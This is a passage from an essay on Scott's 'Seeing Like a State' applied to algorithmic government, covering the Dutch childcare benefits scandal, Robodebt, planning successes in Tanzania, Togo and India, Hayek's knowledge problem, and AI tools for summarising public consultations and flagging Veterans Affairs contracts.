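The Dutch scandal did involve a learned model, but the model was not what made small mistakes so expensive. The Dutch government pays families benefits as monthly advances and settles what they were entitled to later, as Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2025) explains. Some families will always have to repay something under such a system, so the repayment rules matter a great deal.

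Childcare benefit covers part of a family's childcare costs, and the parents pay the rest. For years the tax administration reclaimed a year's entire benefit if parents could not prove they had paid their full share. Suppose childcare costs €12,000, the benefit is €10,000, and the parents can prove they paid only €1,500 of their €2,000 share. Under a proportional rule, the administration would recognize €11,500 of costs and grant ten-twelfths of that amount, or €9,583, so the parents would repay €417. Under the all-or-nothing rule, they would owe €10,000, about 24 times as much.

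The debts could then spread to a family's other benefits. Blik op nieuws' *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden* describes a mother from whom the tax administration reclaimed childcare benefit for 2007 and for every year from 2011 to 2017. It deducted some of the money from her housing, healthcare and child benefits, and a court later called the result a snowball effect. A clerk could have made the same reclaims and deductions without an automated system.

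### How the risk model chose families

The tax administration used a risk model between 2013 and 2019 to decide which applications to check. Data analysts and enforcement staff chose the inputs from past experience, and the model gave each one a weight, according to a government letter in Officiële bekendmakingen, the official gazette. The model scored applications by what Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) calls their "risk of inaccuracy", which includes honest paperwork mistakes as well as fraud. An official then reviewed the highest-scoring applications by hand.

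The inputs to the risk classification model for childcare benefit changed from year to year. Officiële bekendmakingen's *Indicatoren gebruikt bij het risicoclassificatiemodel voor kinderopvangtoeslag door de jaren heen* lists the distance from home to the childcare provider, the number of times an applicant had moved, changes in how the family received its payments, the number of people registered at the address, and outstanding debts to the agency. Including debts could have created a feedback loop, because a family that lost a year's benefit over a small gap in its paperwork would have a large debt, which might make it look riskier the following year.

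According to LINDA., the finance ministry confirmed to journalists that the model had also used low income as a factor since at least March 2016, and that a higher income lowered the score. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) adds that applicants without Dutch nationality received higher scores.

The people the model selected most often were single, had low incomes and did not have Dutch nationality, according to an official analysis described in a letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament. No single input, however, was enough to put someone in the highest risk group. NL Times' *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often* (2022) reports that the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights examined all applications from 2014 and 2018 and found that the authorities were up to twice as likely to select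 parents of foreign descent for checks.

The model could have been fairly accurate despite these differences, since families with low or changing incomes may well need more corrections, and a model trained to find corrections would then select them. It could still discriminate. The Dutch data protection authority ruled in July 2020 that using nationality in the model was unlawful and discriminatory, and the tax administration was later fined, according to a document from the Eerste Kamer (2024), the Dutch upper house.

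The tax administration also kept secret blacklists of people it suspected of fraud, sometimes because of unsubstantiated tips. According to the AI Incident Database, being on a blacklist raised a parent's risk score, and parents could not find out why they were listed or defend themselves.

### What Dutch officials and judges knew

Dutch politicians had demanded a harder line on benefit fraud after a 2013 scandal over Bulgarian gangs. Officials might end up in the news if they let a fraudster through, but they were following the rules when they reclaimed too much from an honest family.

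In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser in the tax administration, wrote a memo saying that the agency had treated a group of parents wrongly and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow this advice. That August the National Ombudsman publicly criticized the agency's treatment of the same parents and called for compensation. The Dutch Ombudsman got the facts right, unlike the Australian one, but could only make recommendations.

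Many parents appealed, but the Council of State, the highest court for such cases, held for years that the law required the all-or-nothing rule. In October 2019 it reversed itself and allowed proportional decisions, and it later acknowledged that it had kept to the strict reading for too long. Until then, a parent could get a proper hearing before independent judges and still have to repay €10,000 over a gap of €500. Publishing the rulings might have encouraged more appeals in Australia, but it would have shown Dutch parents that they were likely to lose.

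The pattern became easier to see when the lawyer Eva González Pérez could compare the files of numerous clients who had used the same childminding agency. Journalists and a few members of parliament then pursued the story, which led to a parliamentary inquiry in 2020 and the government's resignation in January 2021. A second inquiry warned in 2024 that the same thing could happen again unless officials changed how they thought about people's constitutional rights, according to DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024).

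### Dutch redress in late 2026

By the end of 2025, 69,577 parents had asked for redress and the government had recognized 43,753 of them as victims, according to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Voortgangsrapportage Hersteloperatie Toeslagen* (2026). They received an average of about €40,400. About 60% got the minimum of €30,000, the finance ministry told the Eerste Kamer (2026).

About a third of the recognized parents, roughly 14,740, did not qualify after a quick first check but did after a fuller assessment, in which officials had more time and information and listened to the parents' own accounts. This looks like good evidence that the files left out something important.

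But some of those later decisions may have been too generous. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) reports that seven people involved in the assessments told the newspaper NRC that at least 20,000 parents wrongly received compensation. If they are right, nearly half of the recognized parents were not victims, and the mistakes cost at least €600 million. Senior officials and politicians reportedly ignored internal warnings about this too, and real victims had to wait longer as a result. An independent committee reviews planned rejections, but planned approvals do not seem to get the same check. After a scandal about harshness, officials were probably reluctant to reject parents' claims.

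Palmen, who wrote the ignored memo, is now the minister responsible for redress. In September 2026 she told parliament that the government might miss its target of offering every eligible parent additional compensation by the end of 2027. Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026) reports that the foundation handling many of these claims was completing about 300 a month but needed to complete at least 675.

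The courts are still deciding who counts as a victim. On 25 November a court in The Hague held the state liable to the children of the mother with eight years of recoveries, because officials should have foreseen the harm to them. The court stressed that the case was exceptional and that its ruling did not make the state liable to every affected child. Members of parliament asked the government about the ruling a week later (Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026, *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*).

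### Scott's conditions inside a democracy

Scott's conditions describe whole countries, but a welfare recipient deals mostly with one agency. The Australian and Dutch agencies could declare a debt, demand proof and start collecting before a judge reviewed the case. The people they pursued were often poor, ashamed and unaware of one another. The agencies therefore had something like the authority Scott had in mind, and their clients had very little power to resist, even though they lived in free countries.

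Democratic institutions still made a large difference. Judges, journalists, lawyers and legislators ended both schemes, and voters could replace the governments responsible, while Soviet peasants had no such help. However, these institutions mostly acted after a pattern of errors became public, and it took years for anyone to piece that pattern together from thousands of private disputes. Two scandals also can't show how often democracies fail in this way, because a scheme that a tribunal or newspaper stops in its first month rarely becomes famous.

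### Would a better model have helped?

Robodebt used simple arithmetic and no machine learning, but even a more sophisticated model could not have worked out from a yearly total what a person earned each fortnight. An income of A$26,000 could belong to a worker who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and owes nothing, or to someone who earned A$1,000 every fortnight, reported no income while on benefits, and owes A$5,850.

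A learned model with more data, such as a person's industry and work history, might have estimated which of these was more likely and helped the department decide whose payslips to request from employers. But if the department had flagged 100,000 people, 80% of whom really owed money, and still billed everyone who couldn't prove otherwise, up to 20,000 people could have received false bills. Better estimates would not have made the scheme lawful either, because the law required actual earnings.

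In the Netherlands, removing nationality from the model would have distributed the harm more fairly but not necessarily reduced it. A more accurate model could even have increased the harm. If it had found three times as many families with a €500 gap in their paperwork, three times as many would have had to repay €10,000.

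## Where central measurement and planning have worked

Robodebt and the Dutch benefits affair became famous because they went wrong, and Scott chose his historical cases for much the same reason. DeLong (1999), in *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots*, asks why Scott's book opens with German forestry. About a century earlier, English farmers had used systematic experiments to learn which crop rotations and nutrients gave the best sustainable yields. A history that began with them would give readers a very different opinion of scientific planning.

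### Scott's choice of cases

Scott's choice to study failures matters more if it leaves out many schemes that met his four conditions without ending in catastrophe. Suppose ten schemes met the conditions and ended in catastrophe. If only 12 schemes have ever met them, the rate of catastrophe is 83%, and any government that meets them should be alarmed, but if 1,000 have, the rate is 1%. Readers of a book about only the ten disasters couldn't tell which rate was right.

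The economist Paul Seabright, reviewing Scott in the London Review of Books, thinks most people prefer stories in which experts fail. He tells one about a couple with no winemaking experience who bought a vineyard in southern France in the early 1970s and followed the advice of two professors. None of his listeners expects the story to end well, but critics soon compared the couple's wine with the best in Bordeaux.

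Seabright's more serious complaint is that Scott treats very different kinds of failure alike. Totalitarian Marxism failed in the sense that the world would have been better off without it. Scientific agriculture caused unforeseen problems, some of them serious, but its achievements were remarkable. Seabright also credits modern hygiene and public health with almost all the fall in infant mortality. By contrast, folk wisdom in many poor countries still held that a dirty, rusting sickle was good enough for cutting an umbilical cord.

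Scott concedes much of this. Alexander (2017), in *Book Review*, notes that Scott admits, among other things, that old unplanned cities were deadly because they lacked sewers and that farm yields rose enormously. Alexander wonders what is left of the argument. What is left is mostly the four conditions, three of which concern ideology and power rather than records. Alexander suspects that speed matters too, because Western farmers could add one improvement at a time and see how it worked. But he also notes that Japan's Meiji Restoration changed almost everything at once and succeeded.

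In *Beyond "the State" and Failed Schemes* (2005), the anthropologist Tania Murray Li points out that scientists, social reformers and charities also try to improve people's lives from outside, so a theory about authoritarian states misses many such schemes. She would also rather ask what a scheme does than why it failed. Her question suits Tanzania's forced resettlement of people into villages, which seems to have left them poorer but better schooled and more attached to their country.

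### Prices as a kind of record

DeLong mainly objects that Friedrich Hayek and other Austrian economists had made Scott's central argument decades earlier. They held that planners can never gather the knowledge scattered among people on the spot, so those people need the freedom and the incentive to act on it. Hayek's solution was the market, but Scott rejected it, writing that global capitalism may be the most powerful force for homogenization today.

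DeLong calls Scott's case against markets "undemonstrated". He argues that companies that try to turn their workers into automatons usually fail and lose their business to competitors that value skill. Shoppers buy bland tomatoes bred for machine picking because they are cheap. Farrell (2007) defends Scott in *DeLong, Scott and Hayek* but wishes Scott had explained his disagreement with Hayek more fully.

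Reamer (2024) supplies some of the missing explanation in *Markets and Metis*. Hayek compared a producer watching prices to an engineer watching the hands of a few dials. Reamer observes that prices are a form of legibility and, like other forms, discard information. Suppose one farm produces a carton of eggs for $3, while another produces it for $2.50 but does $1 of damage to a river. The second carton costs society more, but a buyer comparing prices would choose it. Someone who buys from a neighbor can at least look at the hens, but this gets harder as the supply chain gets longer.

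However, markets may discard as much information as planners do and still cause fewer disasters, because people can more easily act on what the price omits. A shopper who hears about the river can buy from another farm the same day, while a Tanzanian farmer could not move to another village.

The anthropologist Fernando Coronil argued in *Smelling Like a Market* (2001) that Scott separates the state too sharply from capitalism. Another anthropologist, James Ferguson, doubted that capitalism standardizes everything it touches. Oil companies in Africa, for example, work from guarded enclaves and have no interest in remaking the society around them. In a reply reproduced in Preserved Stories' *The link between James C. Scott's Seeing Like a State (1998)*, Scott accepts the point for oil but argues that companies selling cars or hamburgers need a much wider social order.

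Scott conceded more in *Some Replies* (Cato Unbound, 2010). He granted that markets standardize, that knowledge is lost in the process, and that the gains in wealth and freedom may still be massive. He thought the important issue was how coercive the process is. His example of a fairly uncoercive process is language, which grammarians would like to control but speakers keep changing to suit themselves.

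This reply shifts much of the blame from simplified records to force. Tanzania provides a rough test, because its government also began a large plan in the 1970s that used much less force than villagization.

### House plots in Tanzanian cities

The Tanzanian government and the World Bank laid out 12 new neighborhoods on mostly empty land at the edges of seven cities, in a program called Sites and Services. They marked out formal plots, built roads (mostly unpaved) and laid water mains. People then paid a fee for a plot and built their own houses.

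Michaels, Nigmatulina and colleagues (2020), in *Planning Ahead for Better Neighborhoods*, compared these places with nearby land that had also been empty but developed with much less planning. They divided the land within 500 meters of each boundary into 50-meter squares and looked for a jump in housing quality at the boundary, where terrain and distance to the city center hardly change.

By the 2010s, houses on the planned side were larger, more regularly arranged and more likely to have electricity, and they had better access to roads and piped water. In Dar es Salaam, the largest city, Michaels and colleagues calculate that the program raised land values by at least $75 to $100 per square meter of plot, in 2017 prices. The program cost no more than $8 to $13 per square meter.

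The costs came decades before these gains, though. At 3% interest, $13 grows to about $37 over 35 years, and at 5% to about $72, nearly as much as the lower estimate of the gain. But residents also used the roads and water during those years, a benefit the later land value doesn't include, so the program probably paid for itself even at 5%.

Part of the difference comes from who moved in. The program targeted households between about the 20th and 60th percentiles of income, which left out the poorest, and richer people gradually arrived. To allow for this, Michaels and colleagues compared houses with the same owner on opposite sides of the line. The quality gap shrank by up to a third but remained large. About 45% of adults in the neighborhoods had no more than a primary education in 2012, so the neighborhoods had not become enclaves for the elite.

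One of the study's measures of quality is whether a building lines up with its nearest neighbor, a kind of order that high modernists admire. The planners drew straight plots, so straight rows of houses don't show that residents live better. Electricity connections are better evidence because the program didn't supply them, and owners had to think their houses were worth connecting.

The researchers attribute this to the way public and private investment support each other. A road and a secure plot make it worthwhile to build a good house, and owners of good houses help maintain the road. Formal plots also stop people from building across the route of a water main.

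Unlike the officials behind villagization, the city planners let people decide whether to come and what to build. This supports Scott's later emphasis on coercion, but the two programs also differed in how much planners needed to know. Urban planners could know very little about a site without ruining anyone's livelihood, because a city clerk's wages don't depend on the soil under the house.

### Finding the poor in Togo by phone

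During the Covid-19 pandemic, Togo's government wanted to send cash to its poorest citizens but had no comprehensive register of them. A research team helped it use satellite images to find the poorest areas and phone records to find the poorest subscribers in those areas. The researchers surveyed a sample of subscribers about their living standards, trained a model to recognize the patterns of phone use that went with poverty, and used it to score the other subscribers.

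*Machine Learning and Mobile Phone Data Can Improve the Targeting* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2021) reports that the phone model made 4 to 21% fewer exclusion errors than the geographic methods the government was considering, but 9 to 35% more than methods that need a full social registry. If a geographic method missed 50 of every 100 poor people, the phone model would miss about 40 to 48. If a registry-based method missed 40, the phone model would miss about 44 to 54.

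Togo could not have built a registry in time, so the first comparison was the relevant one in the emergency. The second matters more for a ten-year program, which would have time to survey households. People would also have time to learn what the model rewards and change how they use their phones, as the participants in Nairobi did. The model still couldn't score anyone who doesn't use a phone, however long the program ran.

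A follow-up by the same team, *Estimating Impact with Surveys versus Digital Traces* (2023), studied a randomized trial of the payments. Surveys found that recipients had better food security and mental health than people who had not been paid. Phone records had been good enough to help decide whom to pay, but estimates of welfare based on phone data did not detect these benefits.

### AI monsoon forecasts for Indian farmers

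In 2025 India's agriculture ministry texted about 38 million farmers AI-based forecasts of when the monsoon would reach their area. The date matters because the first showers may not be the start of the monsoon, and seedlings can die in the dry spell that follows.

An example shows what a forecast could be worth. Suppose a farmer who sows at the first showers earns 10,000 rupees an acre if the monsoon has begun, but loses 5,000 if it hasn't, which happens one year in three. Waiting earns 6,000 either way. Without a forecast, the farmer should wait, because sowing early every year would earn an average of only 5,000. With a perfect forecast, the farmer would sow early in two years out of three and earn an average of 8,667. A forecast that is right 80% of the time would still raise the average to 7,400. A neighbor with a well can water the seedlings through a dry spell, and so can sow early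 even when a false start is forecast.

The best evidence on how farmers respond comes from a trial of a monsoon forecast that predated the 2025 AI system. In *Long-Range Forecasts as Climate Adaptation*, Burlig, Jina and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 250 Indian villages to receive a forecast, an offer of insurance or neither. Farmers whose forecast was worse than they had expected planted substantially less land, while those whose forecast was better spent more on inputs such as seed and fertilizer. Some also changed which crops they grew.

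Forecasts change planting, but their effect on income is harder to establish because farm profits vary widely between households and from year to year. The value of a forecast also depends on its accuracy, so results for one system may not apply to another. In the ministry's phone surveys after the 2025 messages, roughly a third to a half of farmers reported changing their plans. But farmers may tell a government caller what they think the caller wants to hear, and changing plans doesn't necessarily improve the harvest.

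### What the plans left to other people

For both the plots and the forecasts, the government planned only part, supplying a road or a date, and left the rest to people who knew their own circumstances and could adapt the plan or ignore it. With the forecasts, the measure was also close to the outcome, and feedback was quick because every farmer soon finds out whether the rain came. Feedback on the city program was slower overall. Owners could see at once whether a road was passable, but researchers took decades to establish that the neighborhoods had done better.

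Togo's program fits less well. Recipients could spend the cash however they liked, but a poor family that the model rejected could not change or ignore the rejection. The model also relied on phone use, a very indirect measure of hunger. The program may have succeeded mainly because the alternatives were worse.

Picking successes and looking for what they share has the same weakness as picking failures, so it helps to check a plan that had these features and still disappointed. The Tanzanian program includes one. It also brought roads and water mains to 12 existing squatter settlements, at about the same direct cost per square meter in the first round ($2.37, compared with $2.20 for the new neighborhoods). Residents were just as free to improve their houses. Yet Michaels and colleagues found housing no better than in nearby areas or in slums without the program, and sometimes worse, and the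 new infrastructure had apparently deteriorated. They think many owners could not afford to rebuild, and people who already had a house had less reason to. The comparison is weaker than the one for the new neighborhoods because the settlements were different to begin with, but it suggests that a modest, flexible plan can fail because people lack money.

### Compulsory vaccination

Compulsory vaccination is a harder test, because it can save many lives while deliberately restricting people's freedom to ignore the plan. If each infected person would pass a disease to $R$ others in a population with no immunity, and a vaccine protects a fraction $E$ of those who receive it, an outbreak will shrink once the vaccinated share of the population exceeds

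$$\frac{1 - 1/R}{E}$$

For measles, $R$ is often put at around 15, and two doses protect about 97% of people. About 96% of people must therefore be vaccinated to stop it spreading, so even 5% refusing would be too many. Refusal also endangers infants too young to have the vaccine, whereas a farmer who ignores a monsoon forecast mostly risks their own crop.

Compulsion is also less likely to go wrong in vaccination than in farming. A vaccine works in much the same way in one village as in the next, while the best planting date can differ. Researchers can also test a vaccine in randomized trials before anyone makes it compulsory. Doctors know most of the important exceptions, such as people with severe allergies or weak immune systems, and can write them into the rule. Freedom to ignore a plan is most valuable when circumstances vary in ways the planner can't see and the person who decides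 bears most of the consequences.

Vaccination campaigns have still needed local knowledge. Scott points out that long before scientists developed a vaccine, people were deliberately infecting one another with mild smallpox, a folk practice called variolation. Late in the campaign to eradicate smallpox, health workers found that outbreaks could continue even where vaccination coverage was high. They relied increasingly on finding each new case and vaccinating the people around it, going from village to village with a picture of the rash and asking whether anyone had seen it.

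## Whether AI that reads text and images still has to simplify

A health worker who asks villagers about a rash hears stories, rumors and directions to somebody's house, but officials in the capital receive only a case count. Large offices have always needed this reduction because officials can add up forms but can't read a hundred thousand stories. A language model can read them, and an image model can process images of every field in a country. So officials may no longer need the first of the six steps toward failure, in which they keep the facts that serve their purpose and drop the rest.

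### Categories that come from the data

The officials Scott describes chose their categories before sorting people into them. In *Learning Like a State*, Fourcade and Gordon (2020) argue that a state with enough data no longer has to simplify society to make it legible, because a machine-learning system can build categories from regularities in the data. Törnberg and colleagues give the example of a city that used residents' Google searches for symptoms of food poisoning to choose which restaurants to inspect, without needing a form that listed every kind of kitchen problem. But this method finds a restaurant only after people have fallen ill, and Fourcade and Gordon worry that states working this way will manage crises instead of dealing with their causes.

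Conventional statistics needs a table, with a row for each person and columns for variables such as age and occupation. Neural networks can also work from text, video and sensor readings, and they classify things by their resemblance to examples instead of by a definition. A programmer would struggle to write a rule for recognizing pictures of cats, because no single feature defines them, but a network trained on enough pictures can weigh fur, paws and teeth together. An office might similarly recognize a family in difficulty. A labor survey has to record someone who works for relatives and takes part of the pay in food as either employed or not. If the office used AI that reads text, that person could just describe the arrangement.

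Kommers, Antoniak and colleagues (2025), in *Meaning Is Not A Metric*, hope that language models can make even the meaning of people's actions legible. They borrow the anthropologist Clifford Geertz's idea of thick description, an account of an action that includes the context needed to understand it. For example, Trobriand Islanders once crossed dangerous water in small boats to trade necklaces and armbands that nobody wore. A table of these trades would make them look pointless, but an anthropologist could explain that the objects brought achievement and social standing. Only people could write such accounts, and they worked far too slowly for a government with millions of citizens. Kommers and colleagues think language models could do part of the work, but their paper argues for trying this and does not test a working system. They also list unsolved problems, such as how to preserve several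 interpretations of the same event.

Categories without names can be hard to challenge. People have much less to dispute in a pattern spread across millions of weights than in a census category. Törnberg and colleagues describe a hiring system at Amazon that learned from past applications and rejected women. The company had removed gender from the data, but the system inferred it from subtler cues.

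People can dispute a model's results without understanding its internal categories. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights could show unequal selection in the childcare benefits affair this way, but it needed data on descent, the kind of conventional variable that learned patterns are supposed to replace.

### What a learned summary discards

The researcher Ali Alkhatib takes the opposite view from Fourcade and Gordon. VentureBeat's *Center for Applied Data Ethics suggests treating AI like a bureaucracy* (2021) reports that he compares algorithms to the abridged maps of scientific forestry, which summarized the world and then helped to transform it. A model's explanations can draw only on its data. If the data include addresses and incomes but no history of housing discrimination, the model may attribute a family's poverty to its postcode.

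More data would fill some of these gaps, but not all of them. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi describe prices, census categories and language models as coarse-grainings, simplified representations that keep some features of a complex thing and discard the rest. Developers train a model to do well on average, accepting worse performance in rare situations for better performance in common ones.

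Suppose 95% of families need 100 euros a month and 5% need 200, and the model can't tell them apart. The single estimate with the smallest average squared error is 105 euros, which is 5 too high for the majority and 95 too low for the minority. Richer input helps here, because a model that reads letters may find the sentence that distinguishes the two groups. But it needs enough examples to learn what the sentence means, and Farrell and Shalizi point out that a model's output may not show when a case is unlike those it learned from.

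Farrell and Fourcade (2023), in *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism*, accept that machine learning discards much less information than paper bureaucracy did. They worry more about feedback. When American lenders refused to lend in poor, mostly Black neighborhoods, anyone who looked at a map could see the pattern, and the residents had a shared grievance. Lenders later scored each borrower separately, and some models now use signals as weak as a phone's average battery level. Borrowers who don't know a category exists can't dispute being put in it or find the other people in it.

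Farrell and Fourcade describe the new systems as self-correcting, since they keep reclassifying people according to how they respond. This works much better for recommending films than for deciding who gets welfare. A streaming service soon finds out that a viewer has stopped watching, but an agency that refuses a family welfare usually doesn't learn what happens to them, so it lacks the evidence to correct its model if the refusal was wrong.

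People who know that a machine will read their documents may also tailor what they write to it. Farrell and Shalizi expect that if senior Chinese officials used AI-generated reports to judge their subordinates, the subordinates would have staff write documents that made them look good. Earlier officials inflated harvest figures for much the same reason. Officials can distort free text in more ways than a grain total, but a careful reader also has more chances to notice a contradiction.

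### Hayek's knowledge problem

In the 1930s the economists Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner argued that a planning board with enough information could run an economy efficiently by setting prices and production targets. Friedrich Hayek replied in 1945 that no board could have that information. People know which truck will travel half empty tomorrow, or where to find spare stock if a delivery fails. They can't put all of this knowledge into words, and some of it would be out of date before it reached the capital. Even if it all arrived in time, no single mind could process it.

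Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* that AI weakens both obstacles. Systems can learn unwritten skills from recordings and transcripts of experts at work. This codifies the experts' knowledge, turning it into records or model weights that others can use without them. Models can also take in far more information at once than a manager can. A shopkeeper once knew better than any distant executive which customers liked peppermint ice cream, but a retailer's headquarters can now learn this from sales data.

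### When central control wins

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig use a model with a headquarters and two local managers, who might run two cafés, to work out who should own the cafés. Each café is worth more if somebody puts effort into it, for instance by learning the neighborhood's tastes. A contract can't specify that effort, so people make the effort only if they expect to share in the gains.

Suppose a little more effort by a manager adds value $v$ when the manager and headquarters run one café together. If headquarters directs both cafés, coordination raises this value to $\lambda v$. A manager who owns a café and works alone gets only $\alpha v$, where $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1.

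The three parties divide the proceeds by the Shapley value, which pays each of them the average of what they add over all the orders in which they could join. There are six orders, and the model assumes the managers can't cooperate without headquarters. A manager joins last in two of the six, and that part of the payment is the same whoever owns the cafés. In one order the manager joins headquarters before the other manager arrives. In the remaining three, the manager works alone. Leaving out the part that doesn't change, a manager's reward for a little more effort is

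$$\frac{\lambda v}{6} \;\text{ under central ownership}, \qquad \frac{v}{6} + \frac{\alpha v}{2} \;\text{ under local ownership}$$

Under central ownership, a manager working alone has no café and earns nothing. Multiplying both rewards by 6 and dividing by $v$ shows that the central one is larger if

$$\lambda > 1 + 3\alpha$$

If a manager working alone achieves a fifth as much as with headquarters, $\alpha$ is 0.2 and $\lambda$ must exceed 1.6 for central ownership to reward the manager more. With a $\lambda$ of 1.8, the manager's reward is $0.30v$ under central ownership and about $0.27v$ under local ownership. Central ownership is always better above this threshold and sometimes better below it, because headquarters also works harder when it owns everything.

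The result changes if managers can't transfer their local knowledge. Even if headquarters owns the second café, it can't use the café without the second manager's knowledge, so a manager who joins headquarters alone brings no coordination gain. The manager's reward under central ownership falls to $v/6$, and headquarters has the same incentive either way. Local ownership is then better whenever $\alpha$ is above zero, however large $\lambda$ is. This is Hayek's conclusion, and it holds only if nobody can transfer the knowledge. If AI makes the knowledge transferable, the condition $\lambda > 1 + 3\alpha$ applies again.

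A second version of the model covers Hayek's other obstacle. With $N$ similar managers and a headquarters that can process information about only $K$ of them, central ownership wins if

$$\lambda > \frac{N}{K}\left(1 + \frac{N+1}{N-1}\,\alpha\right)$$

With 100 cafés and an $\alpha$ of 0.2, a headquarters needs a $\lambda$ above 12 if it can track only ten cafés, but only about 1.2 if it can track all 100.

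Companies were centralizing in this way long before language models. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer at headquarters to tell each store when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig list cases where decisions should stay local, such as rare situations with little data, but expect these cases to make up a smaller share of the economy as AI improves.

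The model is about who owns a business. Caseworkers don't own the benefits office, so the closest equivalent is probably having the final say in a case. A caseworker has more reason to ask a family questions if she can act on the answers than if a computer will decide from the file. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that centralization can reduce people's incentive to develop their skills. If that happens, an agency that codifies what its staff know today might find in ten years that they have learned very little since.

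### Knowledge that moves outward

In the published reply *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, Goldfarb accepts that AI can make unwritten knowledge transferable but points out that much of this knowledge is held at headquarters. In a franchise, for example, the manual already spells out many local decisions, and the local owner is more likely to lack headquarters' skill in marketing and managing supplies. If AI provides that skill, the owner may no longer need the franchise. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig agree that AI can have this effect, but think central control will still prevail where coordination matters a lot.

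The same could happen in government. A good language model could give a village official legal advice that once required a ministry, and a benefit claimant help that once required a lawyer. But an AI adviser could not have told Robodebt's victims about the tribunal's rulings against averaging, because the tribunal hadn't published them. Goldfarb's argument depends on people being able to get the documents as well as the model.

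Another objection is that some knowledge doesn't exist until somebody acts. Farrell and Shalizi draw on Herbert Simon, who studied administration and early AI, to argue that officials at every level keep revising their goals and methods as they work. A housing inspector may notice a child's cough, ask about it and find mold behind a wardrobe. No system could have obtained that fact from the inspector the day before, because the inspector didn't know it yet.

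This objection is a good one against deciding cases from a central file, but weaker against AI in general. An AI agent can also ask a follow-up question or call an employer, and learn something nobody had recorded. It would need permission to do so, and enough freedom to change course when the answer was surprising. An agency that allowed this would give the agent something close to an official's discretion.

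### AI summaries of public consultations

Public consultations are a fairly direct test of whether AI can preserve the information that forms leave out. The British government runs about 600 a year, and some attract more than 100,000 responses. Its AI tool, Consult, proposes a list of themes for each question, officials edit the list, and a language model then assigns themes to every response. The tool accepts free text but still converts it into categories and counts.

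*Consult Evaluation* (2025), by the Incubator for AI, the government team that built Consult, tested the tool on a consultation about disability benefits. Reviewers checked 87,738 responses. The evaluation measures agreement with an F1 score, which is twice the number of themes that two lists share, divided by the combined length of the lists. If Consult assigns themes A and B and the reviewer assigns A, B and C, the score is 4/5, or 0.8. On average, Consult scored 0.816 against a reviewer, while two reviewers scored 0.710 against each other.

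This comparison favors the tool because the reviewers started from its answers and changed those they disagreed with. Suppose two reviewers each change a different 20% of the answers. Each would then agree with Consult on 80% of responses but with the other reviewer on only 60%, even if every change was an improvement. The median reviewer spent 19 seconds on each response, which may be enough for a short one but leaves little time to question the list of themes.

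The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) includes a fairer test, in which neither the tool nor the human analysts had access to the other's work. The tool found about 75% of the themes that people had found and scored 0.75 when assigning themes to responses. In live use, where researchers corrected the tool's assignments instead of starting afresh, the score was 0.93. The two tests used different questions, so starting from the tool's assignments may not explain the whole difference.

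A score of 0.75 may be good enough for finding out what most people think. In another evaluation, *Scot Gov NSCP Evaluation Report* (French, Ryall and colleagues, 2026), Consult scored 0.76 on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures and ranked the themes almost exactly as expert reviewers did. The Department for Transport estimates that its tool saves 50 to 70% of the cost and time of responding to a medium-sized consultation.

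Rare views are the harder case. The disability benefits evaluation also compared rankings, but left out themes that appeared in fewer than 5% of responses. On a question with 5,000 responses, 249 people could make the same point without affecting that comparison. Reviewers added 19,047 theme assignments and removed 6,498, so Consult seems to miss points much more often than it adds wrong ones. For 4.5% of responses, reviewers found a substantive point that no theme on the list covered. The tool did perform equally well for people with and without a disability.

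*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how well language models represent minority opinions when they summarize 1,000 opinions at a time. Participants said whether they considered their own opinion a minority one. Every model represented minority opinions less well than other opinions. For one question, about tariffs, the study attributes the gap to the small number of minority responses, which made them easier to overlook.

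Human analysts overlook rare views too. They often build their list of themes from a sample of 100 to 200 responses. If one person in 200 makes a point, a random sample of 200 will miss it about 37% of the time (0.995²⁰⁰). An AI tool reads every response, so the point at least has a chance of being included, and the transport department's tool looks specifically for rare themes. Agreement scores don't answer whether AI loses more minority views than the existing process, and that question is still open. *When Models Disagree* (2026) similarly argues that the usual evaluations check whether a model has correctly identified a commenter's position, but not whether its themes preserve the variety of arguments. It uses 1,260 comments on a US rule about what food stores must stock to take part in a food-benefit program.

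Much more information is lost if AI writes the comments instead of summarizing them. *DOCKET* (2026) compares language models' feedback on proposed US regulations with the comments people submitted. About 60% of the models' claims were about procedure, compared with 16% of people's. Claims based on experience made up 0.8% of what the models wrote. An agency that used simulated comments to save time would learn a lot about its legal drafting but almost nothing about how the rule would affect a particular shop.

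### Contracts at Veterans Affairs

A consultation summary is only one of the things a minister considers, but in 2025 a language model came closer to making government decisions itself. DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting project, used one to mark contracts at the US Department of Veterans Affairs for possible cancellation. ProPublica reported in June 2025 that the program marked more than 2,000 contracts after reading only about the first 10,000 characters of each, roughly 2,500 words. It also valued more than a thousand of them at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000.

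The department had canceled at least two dozen of the marked contracts by the time of the report, but it might have canceled some of them anyway. The engineer who wrote the program told ProPublica that nobody should simply run it and follow its output.

Some of these faults are easy to fix. Current models can read a whole contract, and a program can look up its value in a database. But even the full text doesn't show what would happen on a hospital ward if the contractor stopped coming. Someone would have to ask the ward's staff, and the people who wrote the program would have to consider the answer relevant. The 10,000-character limit unnecessarily restricted what the model saw of each contract, but even with unlimited text, the instruction to look for contracts to cancel would have kept the review narrow.

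### One shared agent or many

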